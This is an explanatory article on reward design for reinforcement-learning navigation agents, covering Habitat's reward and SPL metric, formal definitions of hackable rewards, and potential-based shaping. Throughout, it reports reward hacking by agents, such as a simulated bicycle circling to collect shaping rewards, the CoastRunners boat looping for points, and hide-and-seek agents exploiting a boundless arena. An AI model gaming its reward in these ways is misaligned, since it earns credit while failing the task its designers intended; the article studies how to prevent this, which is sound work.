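# Reward design and objective bias in deep reinforcement learning for navigation

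## How a navigation agent is rewarded and how it is scored

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error to control an agent, such as a simulated robot or a car. After each step, a formula called the reward function gives the agent a number, and training adjusts the network to increase the sum of these numbers. Choosing the formula is called reward design. In navigation, it is easy to check whether a robot has arrived, but an untrained agent moving at random almost never arrives, so a reward for arrival alone gives it almost nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add rewards for getting closer and penalties for wasting time, and each addition can change which behaviour earns the highest total reward.

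### One robot sent to one point

Habitat is a simulator of photorealistic indoor scenes, many of them scans of real houses. In *Habitat*, Savva, Kadian and colleagues (2019) placed a virtual robot, a cylinder 0.2 m wide and 1.5 m tall, at a random spot on the floor and gave it the coordinates of a target but no map. At each step, the robot could move forward 0.25 m, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop.

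The *state* is the full situation in the simulator at a given moment, including the layout of rooms the robot has never seen. The robot receives only an *observation*: a camera image, a depth image or both, plus an idealised GPS and compass reading. Some of the robots in the experiment were blind and had only the GPS and compass. The robot's *policy* is the rule that turns what it has observed so far into a probability for each action. An *episode* is one attempt, from the robot's placement until it stops or uses up its 500 actions.

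During training the simulator also computes a reward after every action:

$$r_t = (d_{t-1} - d_t) - 0.01, \quad \text{plus } 10 \text{ on reaching the goal.}$$

Here $d_t$ is the geodesic distance to the target, the length of the shortest walkable path around the walls. A forward step straight along that path earns 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24, and a turn on the spot earns −0.01.

What training tries to raise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode with later ones scaled down:

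$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t .$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *DD-PPO* (Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues, 2019), which trained a similar robot on far more experience, set it to 0.99. At that value, an arrival bonus of 10 adds about 5.5 to the return if it comes at step 61 and about 3.0 if it comes at step 121, so discounting also penalizes slowness, in addition to the explicit penalty of 0.01.

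Both teams trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method. The robot acts under its current policy for a number of steps. For each step $t$, the algorithm then adds up the discounted rewards that followed, $R_t$, and subtracts the network's prediction of that sum, $V_t$. The difference, $R_t - V_t$, is the *advantage*, which measures how much better the robot did than predicted. The update makes the action at step $t$ more probable in similar circumstances if the advantage is positive, and less probable if it is negative. PPO also clips the update to keep the new policy close to the one the robot used to gather the experience.

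This calculation credits an action with the reward that follows it, even if the action did not cause that reward. If the robot spins pointlessly and then walks to the target, the spin gets some of the credit. This is noise in a single episode, and most of it should average out over the 75 million steps that Savva and colleagues used. But the credit does not average out for a behaviour that reliably comes before higher reward, whether or not the designer intended that behaviour.

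### Four tasks and the STOP action

The robot above has a *point goal*. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018), a working group's recommendations for testing such agents, also describes the *object goal*, where the robot receives only a category such as "refrigerator" and must find one. With an *image goal*, the robot must reach the position shown in a picture. In *instruction following*, also known as vision-and-language navigation, the robot receives directions in ordinary language. *Core Challenges in Embodied Vision-Language Planning* (Francis, Kitamura and colleagues, 2021) defines this task as predicting the sequence of actions that aligns most closely with the instruction.

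All four end when the agent issues a STOP action (some papers call it DONE or END), and the evaluator checks the agent's position at that moment. Some earlier protocols declared success as soon as the agent came near the goal. Anderson and colleagues objected that this credits an agent for stumbling on the target without recognising it, and they ruled that an episode without the signal is a failure however close the agent came.

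The distance from the goal that counts as success varies considerably. Savva and colleagues required 0.2 m, while *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (2022) uses 0.36 m for the same kind of task. Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, allow 1 m. For following instructions, the usual threshold is 3 m, according to *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026). When the goal is an object, distance alone is not enough, since a robot can be within a metre of a chair with a wall in between. Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020), in *ObjectNav Revisited*, ask that the robot stop at a place it can physically occupy, within about 1 m of the object's surface, with the object in view or, in a looser version, visible if the camera were turned the right way.

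Stopping correctly is hard. In tests on RoboTHOR, a set of indoor scenes, *A General Purpose Supervisory Signal for Embodied Agents* (2022) found that object-seeking agents trained by reinforcement learning alone used the END action wrongly in 45% of episodes. Researchers who study instruction following track this problem with the *oracle success rate*, which counts an episode as a success if the agent was inside the success radius at any time. When this rate is much higher than the ordinary success rate, agents are often reaching the goal but failing to stop there.

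### Success rate and SPL

The *success rate* is the share of episodes that end in a valid STOP. It takes no account of the route, so Anderson and colleagues proposed a second number, *success weighted by path length* (SPL):

$$\text{SPL} = \text{mean over all test episodes of}\;\left( S \times \frac{L}{\max(L, P)} \right)$$

In each episode, $S$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $L$ is the length of the shortest route from start to goal, and $P$ is the distance the agent travelled.

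If the shortest path to a target is 10 m, a robot that reaches it after travelling 12.5 m scores 10/12.5 = 0.8. A robot that wanders through two extra rooms and arrives after 25 m scores 10/25 = 0.4. Over those two episodes, the success rate is 100% and the SPL is 0.6.

Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average path efficiency of the successful episodes. On test scenes from Gibson, a dataset of scanned buildings, Savva and colleagues report a success rate of 0.89 and an SPL of 0.79 for the robot with a depth camera, and 0.62 and 0.42 for the blind robot. In successful episodes, average path efficiency was therefore about 0.89 for the depth robot and 0.68 for the blind one.

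SPL has gaps that its users acknowledge. Batra and colleagues point out that it counts distance travelled but not turning, so a robot can spin through a full circle before every move without lowering its score. It also gives every failure 0, so a robot that crosses 30 m of building and stops just outside the success radius scores the same as one that never moved. *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* reports a variant, SoftSPL, that replaces the yes-or-no success term with the fraction of the starting distance to the goal that the robot covered. SPL also leaves out contact with obstacles, which Anderson and colleagues list among optional extra measures. When the robot has to search for the goal, it can't be expected to match the shortest path, because that would require knowing where the goal is. *StopWatch* (2026) therefore adds a version that compares the robot's path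 with an expert explorer's.

### Task, reward and metric

People discussing a navigation result can easily confuse the intended task, the reward function and the evaluation metric. The intended task is what the designer wants done, such as "get to the kitchen promptly and don't damage anything". The reward function is the formula used to train the agent. The metric is the formula researchers use to compare trained agents. Savva and colleagues supplied rewards only in the training scenes; in the test scenes, the agent acts without rewards and the researchers score it.

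The same behaviour can score very differently on the training reward and on SPL. The table applies the Habitat formulas to the 10 m example, without discounting. The assumptions are that the robot receives the bonus for a valid STOP and that it makes ten turns on the shorter routes and twenty on the long one.

| Episode | Path | Actions | Sum of training rewards | SPL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
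| Fairly direct success | 12.5 m | 61 | 19.39 | 0.80 |
| Roundabout success | 25 m | 121 | 18.79 | 0.40 |
| Stops 0.25 m from the target | 12.25 m | 60 | 9.15 | 0 |
| Stops at once | 0 m | 1 | −0.01 | 0 |

Doubling the path length halves the SPL but reduces the undiscounted sum of rewards by only 3%. With a discount factor of 0.99 the reward difference is much larger, which is one reason to check the discount factor before judging a reward formula. The near miss and the episode in which the agent never moves have the same SPL, but their training rewards differ by more than nine points. Turning a full circle on the spot takes 36 actions, which lowers the training reward by 0.36 and doesn't change the SPL.

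A designer can partly close the gap between the reward and the metric by putting the metric into the reward. Wijmans and colleagues replaced the flat bonus with 2.5 times the episode's SPL. This aligns training with evaluation but doesn't address any part of the intended task that SPL leaves out.

*Objective bias* here means a systematic tendency in behaviour that comes from the chosen reward and that the intended task does not call for. This excludes occasional mistakes and habits that have other causes. For example, Savva and colleagues noticed that their blind robots seemed to "hug" walls on the way to the target. The lack of sight seems to explain most of this habit, because robots with depth sensors took much cleaner routes even though they trained on the same reward, which had no penalty for touching a wall. A clean test for objective bias changes the reward, keeps the sensors and scenes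 fixed, and checks whether the behaviour changes.

Objective bias may be mild, as when a robot cuts corners a little too closely but still reaches its destination. In severe cases, called *reward hacking*, an agent earns high reward through behaviour that fails the intended task.

### When a reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal definition. Suppose there is a true reward function that captures the intended task completely, and a *proxy*, the one the designer actually uses. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

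$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

In words, some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true one.

For example, a robot might be able to reach the kitchen by a tight route that is 10 m long and scrapes a cabinet, or by a wide route that is 12 m long and touches nothing. The tight route takes 47 actions, including six turns, and the wide route takes 59, including ten turns. With the Habitat reward as the proxy, the tight route earns 19.53 and the wide one 19.41. If the true reward is the same formula minus 5 for scraping a cabinet, the tight route earns only 14.53, while the wide one still earns 19.41. Switching from the wide route to the tight one therefore raises the proxy reward by 0.12 but lowers the true reward by 4.88. SPL is also higher for the tight route, at 1.0 compared with 0.83,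 so the proxy reward and the metric both favor the route that is worse for the intended task.

The natural repair is to add a penalty for contact, but the proxy and true reward functions can still be a hackable pair if the penalty is too small. Suppose the designer sets it at 1 when the damage merits 10. Ignoring the small step penalties, the wide route earns 20 under both functions, the tight route earns 19 under the proxy and 10 under the true reward, and stopping at once earns 0 under both. The two functions rank these three behaviours in the same order, but they can disagree when policies are random. A robot that takes the wide route nine times in ten and otherwise stops at once averages 18 under both functions. Switching from that policy to always taking the tight route and scraping the cabinet raises the proxy reward to 19 but lowers the true reward to 10.

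Skalse and colleagues prove that this is generally the case. Over the set of all policies, including randomised ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because expected return is linear in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Mixing two behaviours therefore mixes their returns in proportion, so a difference in how much better one behaviour scores can become a difference in which behaviour scores higher. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy does not help, as the example with 18 and 19 suggests.

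An imperfect proxy can be unhackable when the list of policies is finite. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no choice of rooms scores strictly higher than another on the proxy and strictly lower on true reward. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair of rewards becomes hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, although it is truly worth less. Roughly, omissions are harmless as long as everything omitted matters less in total than any single thing the proxy includes.

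The general theorem should worry a designer less than its wording suggests. In the repaired kitchen example, the wide route is the best policy under both the proxy and the true reward, so training that runs to the end finishes with the right policy. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict and say that a hackable pair is far from certain to produce hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call it "clearly too restrictive". They want a definition that separates reasonable proxies from irrelevant ones and states how low the true return must fall to count as hacking. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates their definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy.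 If the reference policy is a careful driver on the wide route, and the correlation holds, then the original reward, with no contact penalty, is hackable and the repaired one is not. This result is more useful for choosing between two reward formulas, though it depends on having a sensible reference policy.

### Flawed rewards and loose simulators

The formal definitions take the environment as given, but in practice people design the simulator as well as the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of firsthand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, divides reward hacking by where the fault lies. In one category, the reward signal is flawed and the agent maximises it by means the scoring rules allow. The paper's example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which the reward was the game's score, which came from hitting targets along the course. The trained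 boat never finished the race. It circled in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared, and scored on average 20% more than human players.

In the other category, the reward may be reasonable, but the environment is under-constrained, and the agent avoids the challenge by exploiting a glitch or a missing rule. In one hide-and-seek experiment, the reward for staying hidden fairly represented what the designers wanted, but the first version of the playground had no boundaries. The hiding team used its head start to grab a wall and run away with it forever.

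The distinction matters because a flawed reward needs a new formula, whereas an environment with loopholes needs bug fixes or explicit constraints. Dharna and colleagues concede that the boundary is fuzzy, and the hide-and-seek researchers changed both the environment and the reward, adding walls and a penalty for straying. Indoor navigation has its own borderline case. A robot in Habitat that drives into a wall at an angle may slide along it, where a real one might stop. A designer can forbid the sliding or penalize the contact, and that choice largely decides whether the behaviour counts as a flaw in the environment or in the reward.

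An agent can fail even when the reward is correct and the simulator is sound. In *goal misgeneralization*, the agent learns a goal that matches the rewarded one during training, then competently pursues it in new situations where the two differ.

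## A simulated bicycle that rode in circles

In 1998, well before deep learning, Randløv and Alstrøm at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, they point out that the agent must stay upright and steer towards the goal at the same time.

In *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), Randløv (1998) describes how the agent first learned to balance. At each time step it received the bicycle's tilt, the first and second derivatives of the tilt, and the angle and angular velocity of the handlebars. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to lean. The only feedback was a punishment when the bicycle fell over. On average, agents fell about 500 times before they learned to balance, and Randløv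 stopped the training once an agent could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

The goal was a point 1,000 m from the start, too far for the agent to find by chance. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore used *reward shaping*, which adds intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away.

The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 m around the starting point. "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function", they wrote. In slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes this passage as a warning about shaping.

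Suppose the agent gets one point for every metre it moves closer to the target and loses nothing for moving away. Each lap of a circle with a 50 m radius takes it about 100 m closer and then 100 m farther away, so each lap earns about 100 points. Ten laps earn about as much as the whole 1,000 m trip to the target, and the agent can keep circling to earn more.

Circling earns these points more slowly than riding straight to the goal. A lap is 314 m long, so the agent earns about a third of a point per metre, compared with a full point per metre on the straight line. But the points from the straight line run out when the bicycle arrives. Which behaviour has the higher return therefore depends on how long the episode lasts and how much the discount factor shrinks later rewards. The agent's behaviour is good evidence that the reward made circling worthwhile, but weaker evidence that circling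 was the best possible policy. A steady curve may also be easier for an unsteady agent to hold than a straight line.

The obvious fix is to penalize the agent for moving away from the goal. A small grid example shows why the size of the penalty matters.

### A loop on a grid

In a simplified version of the problem, the bicycle starts on a grid, 10 squares west of the goal, and moves one square at a time in any of the four compass directions. Reaching the goal ends the episode and earns a reward of 10. Each step that reduces the distance to the goal, counted in squares, also earns 1, and each step that increases it earns 0.

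Riding straight to the goal takes 10 steps and earns 10 + 10 = 20. If the bicycle instead goes east, north, west and south, it returns to its starting point. Its distance from the goal goes 10, 9, 10, 11, 10, so the four steps earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, or 2 per loop. Without discounting, ten loops match the direct ride and every further loop beats it. If the episode lasts at most 100 steps, looping 22 times and then riding to the goal earns 64, more than riding straight there or only looping.

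With discounting, whether looping forever earns more than riding to the goal depends on the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.99, looping has a return of 50.0 and riding to the goal has a return of 18.7. At γ = 0.9, the returns are 5.0 for looping and 10.4 for riding to the goal. The better option changes at about γ = 0.97. The same reward formula can therefore favor reaching the goal in one training run and looping in another that differs only in its discount factor.

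Suppose the designer now subtracts 0.5 for each step away from the goal. The rewards around the loop are 1, −0.5, −0.5 and 1, so the bicycle still gains 1 per loop. A penalty of 2 makes it lose 2 per loop, but also penalizes necessary detours. A bicycle that has to ride three squares away from the goal to get round a wall, and three squares back, would lose 3. Only a penalty of 1 makes the loop and the detour both total zero.

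A time penalty removes the problem only if it is large. In Klassen's version of the puzzle, the bicycle moves along a line, with a penalty of 1 for every step and a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward then gives a net reward of 2 and a step back gives −1, so riding back and forth earns 1 every two steps.

### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out the general form of the balanced charge. Give every state $s$ a score Φ(s), called its *potential*. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, add to the original reward

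$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This is *potential-based shaping*. The theorem is that a policy is optimal with the added reward if and only if it is optimal without it. The potential can be any function of the state, even a bad guess about where the agent should go.

To see why, add up the shaping rewards over an episode that visits states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{N} \gamma^{\,t-1}\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})\big) = \gamma^{N}\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

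Step 1 contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) and step 2 contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the terms in Φ(s₁) cancel. The same cancellation happens at each later step, so the sum after N steps is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). In an episode that never ends, γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero, provided γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's expected return from a given start therefore changes by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

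Klassen notes that potential-based shaping preserves near-optimal policies as well as the optimal one. For example, a policy that falls 0.3 short of the optimum in the shaped task also falls 0.3 short in the original task.

Klassen lists two more conditions that the theorem needs if γ = 1. There must be a final state that the agent can't leave and where it earns no more reward, and every policy must eventually reach that state with probability 1. A bicycle that can circle forever violates the second condition, so an undiscounted version needs a time limit or another guaranteed ending.

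A natural potential for the grid is minus the distance to the goal, so Φ is −10 at the start and 0 at the goal. Without discounting, the four steps of the loop now earn 1, −1, −1 and 1, which add up to zero.

At γ = 0.99 the steps earn 1.09, −0.90, −0.89 and 1.10, so a lap still earns about 0.39 after discounting. This gives the loop no advantage. An agent that loops forever collects exactly 10 in discounted shaping rewards, and so does an agent that rides straight to the goal, because both start from a potential of −10. The table gives the returns with the arrival reward of 10 alone, with the one-sided bonus added, and with the potential-based reward added.

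| Reward | Discount factor | Ride to the goal | Loop forever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrival only | 0.9 | 3.87 | 0 |
| Arrival only | 0.99 | 9.14 | 0 |
| Arrival + 1 per step closer | 0.9 | 10.39 | 5.03 |
| Arrival + 1 per step closer | 0.99 | 18.70 | 50.00 |
| Arrival + potential-based | 0.9 | 13.87 | 10.00 |
| Arrival + potential-based | 0.99 | 19.14 | 10.00 |

In both potential-based rows, the gap between the two behaviours is the same as it was with the arrival reward alone.

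The reward has to depend on the change in the potential, not on the potential itself. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares these two uses of the same score on a locomotion task. On the grid, a designer might reward the bicycle at every step with 10 minus its distance from the goal. The bicycle could then move back and forth between the square next to the goal and the one behind it, earning 9 and 8 in alternation indefinitely, while reaching the goal would earn the bonus once and end the episode. Rewards for indoor robots usually depend on the change in distance, which penalizes moving away from the goal, although the usual formula omits γ.

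Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, and it is easy to overstate. Take any added reward that is not potential-based. Then there is some task, meaning some set of transition probabilities and some original reward, in which adding it makes the agent's best policy a bad one for the original reward. The result does not imply that such a reward causes harm in every task. The one-sided bonus on the grid is not potential-based, yet at γ = 0.9 the direct ride remains better than the loop. A designer who knows how the environment works can sometimes show that a particular bonus is safe there. What the converse rules out is a guarantee that holds without such knowledge. (Multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant is always safe too, but it adds no guidance.)

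### Where an episode ends

Navigation episodes do end, so the term γᴺΦ(s_N) does not shrink to zero. Its value depends on where the agent finished, and therefore on what the agent did. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that this dependence can reverse the agent's preferences even when the shaping reward has the form that Ng, Harada and Russell prescribed.

In his example, an episode can end in a good state, which earns 100, or a bad state, which earns 0. The designer has mistakenly given the bad state a potential of 1,000 and the good state a potential of 10, and the agent starts from a state with potential 0. With shaping, entering the bad state earns 1,000γ and entering the good state earns 100 + 10γ. The agent therefore chooses the bad state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, as any discount factor used for navigation would be.

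The fix is to set the potential of the final state to zero, whatever the potential function would otherwise give. The shaping rewards then add up to −Φ(s₀) in every episode. Grześ had once proposed giving no shaping reward on the last step instead, but he explains that this fails because the states just before the two endings could have the same misleading potentials, and the agent would already have collected the difference.

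The rule also applies when a time limit cuts an episode short. The state the agent is in when time runs out counts as a final state, so its potential has to be zero at that point, though the same state can keep its ordinary potential in other episodes. This is easy to get wrong because the state looks like any other.

Suppose that in the grid there is no discounting and the bicycle can choose between two plans. The cautious plan always brings it to the square next to the goal just as the time runs out. The bold plan reaches the goal 40% of the time and otherwise ends where it began. Under the original reward, the cautious plan earns 0 and the bold plan earns 4 on average. If the designer uses minus the distance as the potential and forgets about the time limit, the cautious plan earns 9 in shaping rewards. The bold plan earns a total of 20 on a success and 0 on a failure, an average of 8,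 so the agent learns the cautious plan and never reaches the goal. If the potential is set to zero at the cut-off, both plans earn 10 in shaping rewards, and the bold plan has the higher average total, 14 against 10.

The corrected reward can look strange in a log, because a bicycle that runs out of time 10 squares from the goal receives a final shaping reward of about +10 even though it failed. This reward only makes up for what the bicycle missed by not getting closer earlier. If the potentials are positive, the correction has the opposite sign, and the last step subtracts the shaping reward the agent has accumulated.

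If episodes can end in only one state, giving that state a non-zero potential is harmless as long as every policy reaches it and there is no discounting, because the potential adds the same amount to every episode's total reward. Klassen's line of squares is an example, with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the line and a potential of 9 at the goal as well.

### What the theorem leaves to the learner

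The telescoping argument shows that potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of all policies. A neural network of limited size may not be able to represent the optimal policy, but shaping still leaves the ranking of the policies it can represent unchanged. Shaping doesn't guarantee that the training algorithm will settle on the best of these. It changes the values that the network has to predict, and the network may approximate the new values better or worse than the old ones.

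Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows what shaping does in algorithms that keep a *Q-value* for each action in each state. A Q-value estimates the return the agent will get if it takes that action in that state. Sarsa(λ), which Randløv and Alstrøm used, is one of these algorithms. Wiewiora proves his result for Q-learning, a close relative, and says it extends to Sarsa.

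He compares two learners. Learner A receives shaping rewards, and its table of Q-values starts at some $Q_0(s,a)$. Learner B receives no shaping rewards, but its table starts at $Q_0(s,a) + \Phi(s)$. After each step, Q-learning moves the entry for the action just taken in proportion to an error, the difference between what the agent now expects and what the table had predicted. For learner A the error is

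$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a).$$

Learner B's estimate for the next state contributes the term γΦ(s'), and its estimate for the current state contributes −Φ(s). If the two tables have changed by the same amounts so far, the learners' errors are equal. These changes are equal at the start, so by induction they stay equal as long as the learners have the same experiences. The tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Most learners choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state, so A and B also choose each action with the same probability.

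For these learners, potential-based shaping amounts to a set of initial guesses. This helps explain the theorem, because an algorithm that reaches the optimum from any initial guess will also reach it from this one. But a poor potential can also slow learning badly. Wiewiora cites earlier work on goal-directed tasks in which learners that started with values below the true ones could need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal even once. In deterministic environments, learners that started with optimistic values needed only polynomial time.

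A good potential is close to the true value of each state. If Φ equalled the optimal value everywhere, the best return in the shaped task would be zero from every state, and the agent could choose well by looking one step ahead. Klassen describes a grid experiment in which Ng, Harada and Russell applied this idea. Each attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction, and each step gave a reward of −1. They estimated that the agent would make about 0.8 squares of progress per step, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and also tried half that.

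Wiewiora's equivalence is exact for tables of Q-values, which modern navigation agents don't use. A similar argument applies to policy-gradient methods such as PPO. If the algorithm adds up rewards to the end of the episode, shaping subtracts the same Φ(s) from that sum whichever action the agent takes in state $s$. This can make the updates less noisy, but it doesn't change which actions they favour on average. Shaping helps more when the algorithm adds up only a few steps and relies on the network's own prediction for the rest, because that prediction is poor early in training and the potential makes up for some of the missing information. How much it helps depends on the network and the task, and can't be derived from the theorem.

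### A boat race and a city

The boat in the video game CoastRunners had a similar problem to the bicycle. It circled in a lagoon hitting the same targets instead of finishing its race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the researchers had included the game in an internal benchmark, assuming that a player's score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The boat kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, but it still scored higher than it could have by completing the course normally.

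DeepMind (2020) attributes the behaviour to a shaping reward that is not potential-based. This seems right, although the game's makers had placed the targets for human players, and the researchers used the game's score unchanged. The boat earned points when it knocked a target over and lost nothing when the target came back. A potential-based version would use the number of targets currently down as the potential, so the boat would lose the points from each hit when the target reappeared. Circling in the lagoon would then earn nothing on balance, but neither would anything else the boat did, unless someone also added a reward for finishing. Potential-based shaping does not change which behaviour is best under the original reward, so it is only useful if that reward describes the task.

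Ng, Harada and Russell also tested a grid where the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Each flag collected raised their potential by a fifth of the estimated number of steps needed to reach the goal directly. The agent's state included the flags it already had, and a flag never reappeared, so the agent could not be rewarded twice for the same progress.

OpenAI instead suggested learning from human demonstrations, asking people to rate the boat's episodes, or inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games. It expected trouble with the last approach, because an agent trained on racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might learn to treat leaving the road as a minor problem even where the consequences are more serious. Published rewards for self-driving cars also have shaping problems.

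In *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map*, Mirowski, Grimes and colleagues (2018) faced the same risk with agents that travel through London, Paris and New York using Google Street View images. The agent sees a small crop of a street panorama and can turn or move forward to the next panorama, about 10 m away on average. Like a courier, it gets a destination, earns a reward on coming within 100 m of it, and immediately gets another, until 1,000 steps have passed. The reward is proportional to the length of the shortest route from where the agent received the destination, so longer trips earn more, but the agent can't increase the reward by taking a detour.

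Destinations can be up to 5 km away, so an untrained agent rarely receives any reward. Mirowski and colleagues partly addressed this with a curriculum that starts with destinations within 500 m and gradually extends the range. The curriculum changes which tasks the agent practises but not the reward formula, so it adds no bonus that the agent could collect repeatedly by moving in circles.

Mirowski and colleagues also tried early rewards, which the agent earns for getting fairly close to the destination, for example within 200 m. An agent could collect these repeatedly by pacing up and down a nearby street without ever reaching the destination. To prevent this, they gave an early reward only once per location.

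This rule is cruder than a potential, but it limits how much reward an agent can gain by delaying. A street that runs straight towards the destination has about ten panoramas between the 200 m and 100 m marks. Without the rule, an agent could step back and forth between two of them, collecting early rewards for the rest of the episode. The rule limits the street to about ten early rewards at most. Some incentive to delay remains, because an agent could still visit the neighbouring streets for their early rewards before making the delivery. But in the courier task each delivery brings a new destination with its own rewards, and delaying leaves fewer of the 1,000 steps to collect them.

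The rule also makes the reward depend on the agent's history. The agent can earn a reward at a street corner on one visit and none on the next, and it can't tell from a single image which visit it is on. The network has a memory and receives its previous reward as an input, so it can in principle keep track. A potential based on distance would avoid this problem, but would require handling the end of each episode correctly. When Mirowski and colleagues compared agents, they counted only the rewards for reaching destinations, so an agent could not improve its reported score by collecting early rewards along the way.

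## Progress rewards in point-goal navigation

The Habitat reward for point goals combines a success bonus of 10, a *progress reward* equal to the reduction in geodesic distance to the goal, $d_{t-1} - d_t$, and a penalty of 0.01 for every step. *GridToPix* (2021) uses the same values for point goals, and Monaci and colleagues use them for image goals. *GLST* (2026), which trains agents to visit a chain of goals, still combines a progress reward, a constant time penalty and a success bonus.

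The reward in DD-PPO differs only in the bonus, which is 2.5 times the episode's SPL. A direct trip of 10 m earns 10 for progress under both formulas. Before step penalties, progress is therefore half of the total reward with the bonus of 10 and four fifths with the DD-PPO bonus. *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* used a flat bonus of 2.5 for the first 2.5 billion training steps and the SPL bonus for the next 2.5 billion.

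This reward works very well when the designer wants short paths. Wijmans and colleagues trained agents for 2.5 billion steps, and the best ones failed in about one validation episode in 1,000 and performed within 3% of an oracle that knew the shortest path. The agents had no map and had never seen the buildings.

The progress reward is negative when the agent moves away from the goal, unlike the bonus that sent the simulated bicycle in circles. Without discounting, it adds up to $d_0 - d_T$, the starting distance minus the final one, so every route that reaches a goal 10 m away earns a total progress reward of 10. By contrast, Mirowski and colleagues acknowledge that an agent in the Street View task could earn slightly more from the early rewards by taking a longer path.

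### Discounting adds a charge for distance

With discounting, the total depends on the route. Take minus the distance as the potential. For a step from distance $d$ to distance $d'$, potential-based shaping, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, would add $d - \gamma d'$. The indoor reward adds $d - d'$ instead, and

$$d - d' = (d - \gamma d') - (1-\gamma)\,d'.$$

The last term penalizes the agent at every step in proportion to its distance from the goal. At γ = 0.99, a robot 10 m away loses 0.1 per step, ten times the explicit step penalty. At 1 m, it loses 0.01, the same as the explicit step penalty. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) derives the same split in reverse, starting with the potential-based reward and separating it into plain progress and a per-step term.

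Adding up the progress rewards over a whole episode shows what the charge does:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1}(d_{t-1} - d_t) = d_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,t-1} d_t .$$

The $d_t$ on the right keeps its final value after the episode ends. The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{t-1}$ add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the robot's distance from the goal, with the most weight on the earliest steps. The progress reward therefore favours getting close to the goal early.

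Suppose a robot faces a goal 10 m away and needs 40 forward steps to reach it. Pausing for ten steps at the start lowers its discounted progress reward by 0.79, while pausing for ten steps with 1 m left lowers it by only 0.07. The difference is a small objective bias, because the robot arrives at the same time either way and someone waiting at the goal would have no reason to prefer one pause over the other.

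An average distance can't be negative, so the formula also prevents any loop from earning more than $d_0$ in total. Stopping short of the goal earns the same total progress reward as standing at that spot forever, so the progress reward gives the robot no incentive to end an episode early or prolong it.

### Shortest paths and fastest paths

Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021), in *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, object that this reward "explicitly encourages the agent to follow the shortest path", even where a longer path would be faster. They compared the standard Habitat robot, which has to stop before it can turn, with a "unicycle" robot that can drive and turn at the same time, as many real indoor robots can. Both could move at up to 0.25 m/s and turn at up to 10 degrees per second, and both chose an action once a second.

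For a goal 10 m to the robot's right on an open floor, the standard robot pivots for nine seconds, then drives straight for 40. The unicycle robot can curve towards the goal from the start, covering about 10.9 m in about 44 seconds. The curve also earns a higher return under the progress reward (12.05 versus 12.00 without discounting, and 9.22 versus 8.69 at γ = 0.99). These figures include a flat bonus of 2.5, which Yokoyama and colleagues used in place of the SPL bonus to avoid penalizing longer paths. In this example, the distance term does not make the shortest path the most rewarding. Without discounting it never can, because every successful route earns the same progress and only the number of steps affects the return.

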